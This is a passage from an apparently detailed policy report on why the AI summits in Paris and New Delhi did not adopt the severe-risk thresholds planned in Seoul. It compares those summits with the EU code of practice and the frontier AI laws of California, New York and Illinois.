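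OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with the code. The framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition from the company's older voluntary policy almost word for word, and its second tier for biological weapons is the old High threshold. The code therefore made thresholds that OpenAI had already chosen part of its legal compliance. The company described most of its tiers for loss of control, which is close to the Seoul ministers' second danger, the evasion of human oversight, as "exploratory". It set no levels for harmful manipulation.

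The code does give several countries a shared procedure. The AI Act applies in all 27 EU member states, but only five of them (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) were among the 27 states that signed in Seoul, alongside the EU itself. The other 22 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, are not part of the arrangement.

### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the EU in one respect, because their legislators put a figure on the harm they want to prevent. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers three ways in which this could happen:

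- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The first and last items correspond to the two dangers that the ministers described in Seoul. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One small difference is that New York counts evading control only if it happens in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

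All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Harm in one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
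| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

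Going by these dates, only California's law was in force in December 2026. It was enacted seven months after the Paris summit, so none of the three laws met the ministers' timetable.

A risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues define it, needs both a level of harm and a level of probability. The states' definition is not quite a threshold because it fixes only the harm. In the illustrative misuse calculation, the low assumptions gave one successful attack about every 1,400 years, and the middle ones gave one about every 14 years. SB 53 does not define "material", so a developer could reasonably call the lower risk immaterial and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

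Counting only the damage from a "single incident" leaves another gap. If a model acting without supervision stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold unless a court treated them all as one incident. The Berkeley researchers had warned that a focus on catastrophes could miss harms that build up gradually, but the single-incident limit could also miss harms that build up quickly.

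Testers also cannot tell from the definition whether a model has crossed a threshold. SB 53 leaves the thresholds to developers, each of which must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature set no minimum level, so a developer could comply with that duty by choosing very lax thresholds, describing them honestly and keeping to them.

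The law still gives the companies' thresholds some force. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so ignoring its own published threshold would be a violation. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Brookings wrote that this turns a "patchwork of self-regulation into a statutory system", though one that covered only about five to eight companies. The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of even the smallest developer subject to the main duties.

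Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor should be able to catch a company that ignored its own threshold, but may have no grounds to object that the threshold was too high.

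California's bill is also relevant to the argument that thresholds were not ready in 2025, because legislators settled on a severity figure through ordinary bargaining, without a reliable estimate of how likely the harm was. Ministers in Paris could have done the same. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at 100 people rather than 50, according to a California Assembly analysis. Later amendments, listed in a California Legislature analysis, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the one for catastrophic risk, giving up the part of the bill that came closest to defining a capability threshold.

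All three states are in the United States, whose federal government has rejected global governance of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine calls their laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate the same models across the country. The laws may also affect other countries, since companies release the same models in many of them. But no other Seoul signatory had a say in the figures.

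### How far the recommendations reached these texts

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators credited their academic source, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with "sound principles" and cited the report on frontier AI policy that the governor had released. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to turn the group's recommendations into law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also says the bill adopted key elements of the report.

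The group's advice on audits took longer to become law. In its final report, the group argued that transparency and independent risk assessment were "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. New York's legislators also proposed audits and then dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in 2026.

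Otherwise, the ideas spread as other states copied SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul offered to sign New York's bill if legislators replaced its text with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, and that they negotiated a few stronger measures back in. She had criticised the original for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then followed the same model. These laws are good evidence that academic advice can make it into law, but that advice was given to a state governor, and the findings in SB 53 do not mention Seoul or any of the proposals for Paris.

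SB 53 exempts information that is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", so developers cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too. This provision resembles the Berkeley researchers' advice not to judge a model only against its rivals. But the legislature appears to have added it in the late amendments that narrowed the bill, so it was more likely a concession to developers than a borrowing from Berkeley.

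In the EU, the connection is through people who worked on both thresholds and the code. Yoshua Bengio had taken part in the Venice meeting that proposed early-warning thresholds, and he chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of another group, had co-written *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The code's tiers follow that paper's approach of relying mainly on capabilities and using risk estimates as an additional guide. But the code's measures on risk acceptance refer only to the AI Act, and companies had used capability thresholds since 2023, so the drafters could have taken the idea from either the paper or the companies.

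METR is the clearest case of influence from civil society. It proposed company frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI acknowledges that proposal in its governance framework. METR has since written a template for companies that want to follow the EU code. In it, METR describes an unacceptable tier as a level of risk that would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures", which is very close to the ministers' phrase "without appropriate mitigations".

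In the most detailed proposal for Paris, the Berkeley team took its 25-point limit from a warning level that Anthropic already used. In December 2025 METR quoted the biological thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and none of them includes such a figure.

### Whether the companies' thresholds count

The main objection is that under the EU code and the state laws each company still picks the level for its own models, so these are not the thresholds the ministers described. A company that sets a strict threshold is delayed while its competitors carry on, and most of the benefit of greater safety goes to the public. The experts in the OECD survey rejected thresholds set by companies alone more firmly than any other arrangement they rated. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a company can change its limits when they become inconvenient.

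Defenders of the companies can reply that theirs are the only thresholds anyone uses. OpenAI delayed Astra under a rule it had written more than a year earlier, without waiting for experts to agree on how to measure risk. No government had a comparable rule to apply. The companies also know their models best and can update a threshold in weeks, whereas the ministers failed to produce a proposal in nine months.

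The reply is strong evidence that capability thresholds were workable earlier than the sceptics thought, but it does not show that the companies chose the right levels. Showing that would require someone outside the companies to compare the levels with the harm the public is prepared to accept, and so far only the AI Office has the beginnings of such a role. The reply also does not address developers that have no thresholds. Six of the Seoul companies had no framework on METR's list, and the American state laws do not require a developer with revenue below $500 million to publish one, however capable its model is.

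## Why the recommendations gained little formal uptake

The governments that met in Seoul had planned to identify thresholds themselves, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration took up any of the recommendations on them. No official body turned the expert work into proposals for ministers, and the Paris and New Delhi hosts left the subject out of their texts. These two failures may have had different causes.

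The unsettled science partly explains both failures, but it does not explain why governments set no new date or why they did not adopt procedures such as audits, which need no agreed figure. The other explanations are institutional and political, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

### Nobody owned the task

If the lack of an owner was the problem, work that had one should have done better under the same governments, as the International AI Safety Report did. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) says the Bletchley summit commissioned the report, which had a chair (Yoshua Bengio), a secretariat and a delivery date. In their AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers noted an interim edition and expected the final one by the same date as the threshold proposals. The final edition came out a week before the Paris summit, with more than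 a hundred contributors according to CSIS, but the proposals were never published.

Bengio's team, which had more time because it started after Bletchley, produced its interim edition in little more than six months. Nine months should therefore have been enough for a first draft on thresholds.

Both hosts then gave the report a cold reception. Governments left it out of the Paris statement, and Transformer complained that the organisers had moved it to a side event. At another event that week, China's former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, told Bengio that it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of the 400 pages in Chinese. Bengio's team published a second edition in time for New Delhi, but governments left that out of their declaration too. The report's owner could continue the work without the hosts' support but could not get it into a summit text.

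Someone responsible for the thresholds would have had a harder job than the chair of the scientific report. A scientific chair can publish a disagreement without resolving it, whereas anyone drafting thresholds has to choose a level, and governments then have to accept it.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the summit series as a whole has no central secretariat or coordinating body, and that nobody tracks whether governments have delivered one summit's commitments by the next. This helps explain how the plan could lapse without any announcement. But the scientific report survived the same changes of host, so it probably mattered more that nobody had been assigned to carry out the plan. The OECD came closest to having that role, but its secretariat collected opinions without a mandate to draft anything for ministers.

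This is strong evidence about the missing proposals but weak evidence about the summit texts. It may also reverse cause and effect, because governments tend to put someone in charge of work they want done.

### The timetable

Much of the expert work came late. The final versions of the Berkeley paper and the OECD survey appeared after the Paris summit, but the hosts had started preparing much earlier. In a note to EU ministers dated 26 November 2024, French officials wrote that working groups had been suggesting deliverables since June, and named three that could become the main ones.

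| Date | Preparations for the Paris summit | Work on thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Working groups begin suggesting deliverables | The ministers' plan is a few weeks old |
| July 2024 | The French envoy says she wants no further voluntary commitments | The OECD opens its consultation |
| September 2024 | Working groups continue | Scientists in Venice propose early-warning thresholds, and the OECD starts its survey |
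| November 2024 | France names three possible main deliverables | The OECD discusses preliminary results, the Berkeley team circulates a draft, and CNAS makes its recommendations |
| December 2024 | The Council of the EU authorises the European Commission to negotiate the statement | The Berkeley team holds a workshop on its draft |
| January 2025 | The Commission shows EU states three drafts | The consultation for the summit publishes its report, with a request for thresholds |
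| February 2025 | Governments adopt the statement | The OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute hold their session |
| March to August 2025 | The summit is over | The revised Berkeley paper and the full OECD survey come out |

The OECD's expert group discussed the preliminary survey results on 14 November, twelve days before France told its EU partners what the summit would probably deliver. A proposal to include thresholds would have had to reach the working groups over the summer, when the OECD was still asking the public what a threshold should look like.

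The timetable explains why Paris had no finished text to adopt, but it explains almost nothing about New Delhi, so lateness cannot be the main cause. The Venice scientists published their scheme five months before Paris and had no more success than the Berkeley team. The CFG brief was also ready before Paris, and it addressed the Seoul signatories by name and asked them to start with risk thresholds. New Delhi is an even better test, because both late documents had been public for five to twelve months by then. India's working group on safe and trusted AI had all of this available when it met in December 2025, as well as the EU's code of practice and California's law, and chose not to write anything prescriptive.

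### The hosts' priorities

France already had other priorities before most of the experts had started work. Anne Bouverot, later the summit envoy, co-chaired a commission on AI that reported to President Macron in March 2024. Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the commission's report largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. The report suggested that others were using those risks to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. The commission gave as an example the Biden administration's order that computing providers report when foreigners trained powerful models, which it saw as an attempt to slow down foreign developers and spy on them.

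Anyone who reasoned this way would have been suspicious of a threshold with duties attached. Pouget wrote that France had already nearly sunk the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. Vance made a similar argument in Paris about incumbents and safety rules, although the incumbents that worried the French were mostly American.

*Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) reports that in the week of the Seoul summit, Macron told technology leaders at the Élysée that Paris "will become the city of artificial intelligence". Two months later, Bouverot told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name partly because the word draws attention to risks and keeps people from being "on the front foot". She asked what a summit about red teaming (testing a model by attacking it) or frontier models would mean for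 citizens around the world, and wanted to talk about cancer detection, education and the climate instead. On testing, she said the summit should take stock of what companies had agreed, but that there should be no further voluntary commitments.

Within a week of that interview, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" frontier risks. In November the French note to EU ministers listed malicious use among AI's risks, but its three possible main deliverables were a platform to help countries build AI capacity, environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer global governance.

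This is the best-documented explanation for Paris, but Bouverot did not mention the ministers' plan in the interview, so the evidence shows that France had other priorities, not that anyone decided to leave thresholds out. She also said that voluntary promises eventually had to give way to standards and concrete actions, which is close to the Centre for Future Generations' argument for thresholds.

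A broad agenda could still include severe-risk thresholds. South Korea had also removed "safety" from its summit's title and added innovation and inclusion to the programme, but ministers in Seoul still wrote the threshold plan. One difference is that Britain, which had started the summit series, co-hosted Seoul but not Paris.

India's priorities are harder to date. At the Paris summit, a year before New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said, "We must democratize technology and create people-centric applications", and called for open-source systems and unbiased datasets, according to Hersey. The New Delhi summit kept to the same themes. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, calls the official framing "inclusion-focused". India's governance guidelines also asked regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes", according to AI Now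 Institute's *Reframing Impact*, an essay published a month before the summit. A government giving its own regulators this advice was unlikely to propose international limits on models. But Modi's remarks show only a general direction, so the case for India rests more on the consistency of its position than on dates.

### The change of government in Washington

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government opposed the kind of cooperation that shared thresholds would have required. If that opposition is why the Paris statement included no shared thresholds, earlier drafts should contain text on them that later drafts lack.

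One change to the Paris statement could reflect the change of US administration. Hersey saw an early draft in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement they only "note" those commitments, and the drafters removed the mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes. The softer wording was already in the draft of 30 January that Transformer published, so the drafters made the change no later than ten days after Trump's inauguration. Hersey does not date the early draft, so they may have made it before he took office.

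Drafts also changed for reasons unrelated to Washington. The European Commission presented versions to the EU's member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Council of the European Union records that the final version reflected their feedback. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the drafters had scaled back the text again, including on human rights, job protections and the environment, and had given UN bodies more prominence and the OECD less. The OECD was the only intergovernmental organisation that had done substantial work on thresholds.

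France had moved away from frontier risks while President Biden, whose government had signed the Seoul plan, was still in office. Bouverot's interview is better evidence of this than the French note of November, because she said in it that nobody knew who would win the American election. France wrote the note three weeks after Trump won, when every government knew that American policy was about to change.

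The final text also fits this explanation poorly, because it kept the language on inclusivity, diversity, the environment and the UN that the Americans reportedly disliked. It would be odd for the hosts to give up thresholds to please Washington but keep all of that, though they might have given up only what they cared about least. The digital rights group Access Now blamed "current geopolitics" for the statement's lack of tangible action, but it was writing about the statement as a whole.

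The change of government probably weakened an already thin paragraph on safety. The change matters more for New Delhi, because the United States would probably not have signed a text with a passage on shared thresholds. But no known draft of the New Delhi text had such a passage.

### Civil society's access

Participants' accounts of both summits are mostly critical. The steering committee for the Paris summit included civil society, and the French Foreign Ministry counted more than 800 participants, from companies to NGOs, in the groups that prepared the summit. But these groups discussed what the summit might deliver, which is different from writing the statement. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation whose director attended, reported criticism that the drafters had not consulted civil society or academia beforehand.

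The American digital rights group EFF complained that industry speakers outnumbered civil society leaders and that no panel in the main programme dealt with discrimination or sustainability. CSIS observed that everyone except industry and investors seemed to be holding "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit" across roughly 100 side events. On 6 February the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) asked that civil society members of expert groups be selected openly and transparently, which suggests that groups did not know how organisers chose these members.

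New Delhi was more open outside its high-level events. Organisers accredited civil society sessions and admitted the general public. Hickok and colleagues, who organised a side event there for more than 400 people, nonetheless concluded that the organisers had set the terms of inclusion themselves instead of negotiating them. Civil society could not attend on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Government bodies helped to organise about 40 percent of the sessions and industry ran another 35 percent, according to Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. Company heads had a round table, but civil society had no plenary of similar standing. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes engagement with civil society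 on rights as "woefully absent from the start".

These accounts agree with one another, although most come from organisations that wanted more influence than they got. It is unclear whether better access would have produced thresholds. The Future Society had unusually good access because it helped to run the official consultation before Paris, which asked for concrete thresholds among many other things. Nick Moës, its executive director, told Transformer that the observatory on AI's energy use was in line with recommendations from that consultation and called it an "important step forward". The statement included the observatory, which matched the hosts' interest in sustainability, but left out thresholds. The people preparing the summit knew about thresholds, since these were on the programme of the official side event.

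Comparing the summits also suggests that poor access was not the main cause of the low uptake. Hickok and colleagues describe civil society's role at Bletchley as limited, and AI Now calls the summits typically invitation-only. Yet Bletchley and Seoul produced firmer language on severe risks than the larger, more open summits in Paris and New Delhi. Poor access kept groups from defending their proposals once the hosts had lost interest, but there is little sign that it caused the loss of interest.

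### Disagreement among the groups

The groups outside the negotiations wanted different things, and even those who wanted to cap computing power did not all want the same cap. CFG and the Berkeley researchers wanted governments to set limits on dangerous capabilities. Before the Paris summit, more than 100 civil society organisations, including TEDIC, signed a declaration about AI's environmental footprint. They asked for public information on planned data centres, an end to fossil fuels in the industry's supply chain, responsible suppliers, public participation, and computing "within limits", by which they meant planetary limits.

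AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, was sceptical of the summits' original subject. It argued that the formal undertakings addressed "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and contained much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. It thought voluntary commitments could create an illusion of progress while companies carried on as before. It also questioned whether groups like itself should engage with the summits, since campaigns against the industry were more effective at the national and local level.

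Free Malaysia Today reported that Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" when it came out. In her view, its wide endorsement, especially by the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Her inference is only partly sound, because Iran and Cuba also endorsed the text, presumably not to please American companies. Countries of all kinds will sign a text that requires nothing of them, so the number of signatures is good evidence that the declaration was weak, but it reveals little about who weakened it.

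Other groups criticized the Paris statement from the opposite side. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, urged countries not to sign it because it was vague and lacked ambition.

These differences do not appear to explain the outcome, because the record shows no group arguing against thresholds and no government citing the division as a reason for doing nothing. AI Now's objection to companies regulating themselves applies to thresholds companies write for themselves but not to thresholds a regulator enforces. The two camps are close on enforcement. The Future Society put thresholds, energy and access on a single list in its Paris consultation.

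The groups that wanted action on present harms did not get much of it either. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomes the Paris statement's mention of information integrity but warns that governments committed to nothing concrete. If the division between the two sides had decided the outcome, governments should have favored one side's demands over the other's, but they did little about either.

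Disagreement may have done subtler damage by letting the hosts present the move away from severe risks as a response to what people cared about. The French commission had emphasised labour disruption, concentrated power and the loss of languages, some of which AI Now also works on. But AI Now saw little of its own programme in the result and complained that what remained in the news was Macron "chest-thumping" about French companies.

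### The number of signatories

Texts with more signatories are usually weaker, and the summits fit that pattern. Only 27 states and the EU planned thresholds in Seoul. About 60 countries then endorsed the Paris statement, and 90 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India wanted a long list of signatories and delayed the declaration by a day to collect more.

The timing of the drafts makes the argument less persuasive. Transformer's draft of 30 January opens with "Participants from XX countries", so the drafters had a text without thresholds before they knew who would sign it. The New Delhi wording hardly changed between the draft of 10 February and publication, even as signatures came in. There is no public record of a country asking to remove a threshold. The hosts chose to write for a large audience from the beginning. Some Seoul signatories could still have published proposals alongside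 the main text, as smaller groups did on other subjects at both summits.

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) defends the declaration's restraint by arguing that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, but practical deliverables such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, which it credits to Bletchley. This is a fair answer to people who expected binding rules, but it does not apply to the Seoul plan, which was a practical deliverable consisting of non-binding proposals for consideration.

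### How the explanations fit together

Several of these causes contributed to others. Because there was no owner, nobody had a reason to fit the expert work to the hosts' calendar, which partly explains why it was late. The hosts chose to invite many more countries, which made agreement on limits harder. Groups with little access and different demands were then poorly placed to remind governments of a plan most of them never mentioned.

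Together, these factors explain the Paris outcome reasonably well. France had turned to other subjects by July 2024, and there was no official proposal that might have changed its mind. The change of government in the United States was a further obstacle. For New Delhi, the expert work was available, but India's preferences and American hostility to shared rules stood in the way.

Three questions remain open. Nobody can yet tell how much of the softening in the Paris drafts was due to Washington and how much to the hosts or the EU's member states. It is also unclear whether the task had no owner by oversight or because no government wanted it. In New Delhi, India's preferences and those of the United States both pointed to a text without thresholds, so the declaration cannot show which of them decided the matter. Certain documents would help:

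| Document | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The Paris drafts of 14 and 21 January 2025 | If the first, from six days before the inauguration, has no thresholds, the new American government did not remove them. If it has them, the French agenda is not a sufficient explanation. |
| The date of the early draft that Hersey saw | Whether the promise to monitor voluntary commitments disappeared before or after 20 January |
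| EU member states' written comments on the drafts | Whether Germany, Italy, the Netherlands or Spain, which had all signed in Seoul, asked for the plan to continue |
| Suggestions to the Paris working group on safety from June 2024 | Whether anyone proposed thresholds as a deliverable, and who turned them down |
| Britain's proposed amendments to the Paris statement | Whether the government that had announced the plan tried to save it |
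| Messages from Britain and South Korea to France after the Seoul summit | Whether the hosts handed over the task or assumed that somebody else had it |
| The terms of reference for India's working group on safe and trusted AI | Whether India excluded thresholds at the start, or the group's members did so later |

The Paris draft of 14 January would be the most informative of these. The British amendments come next.
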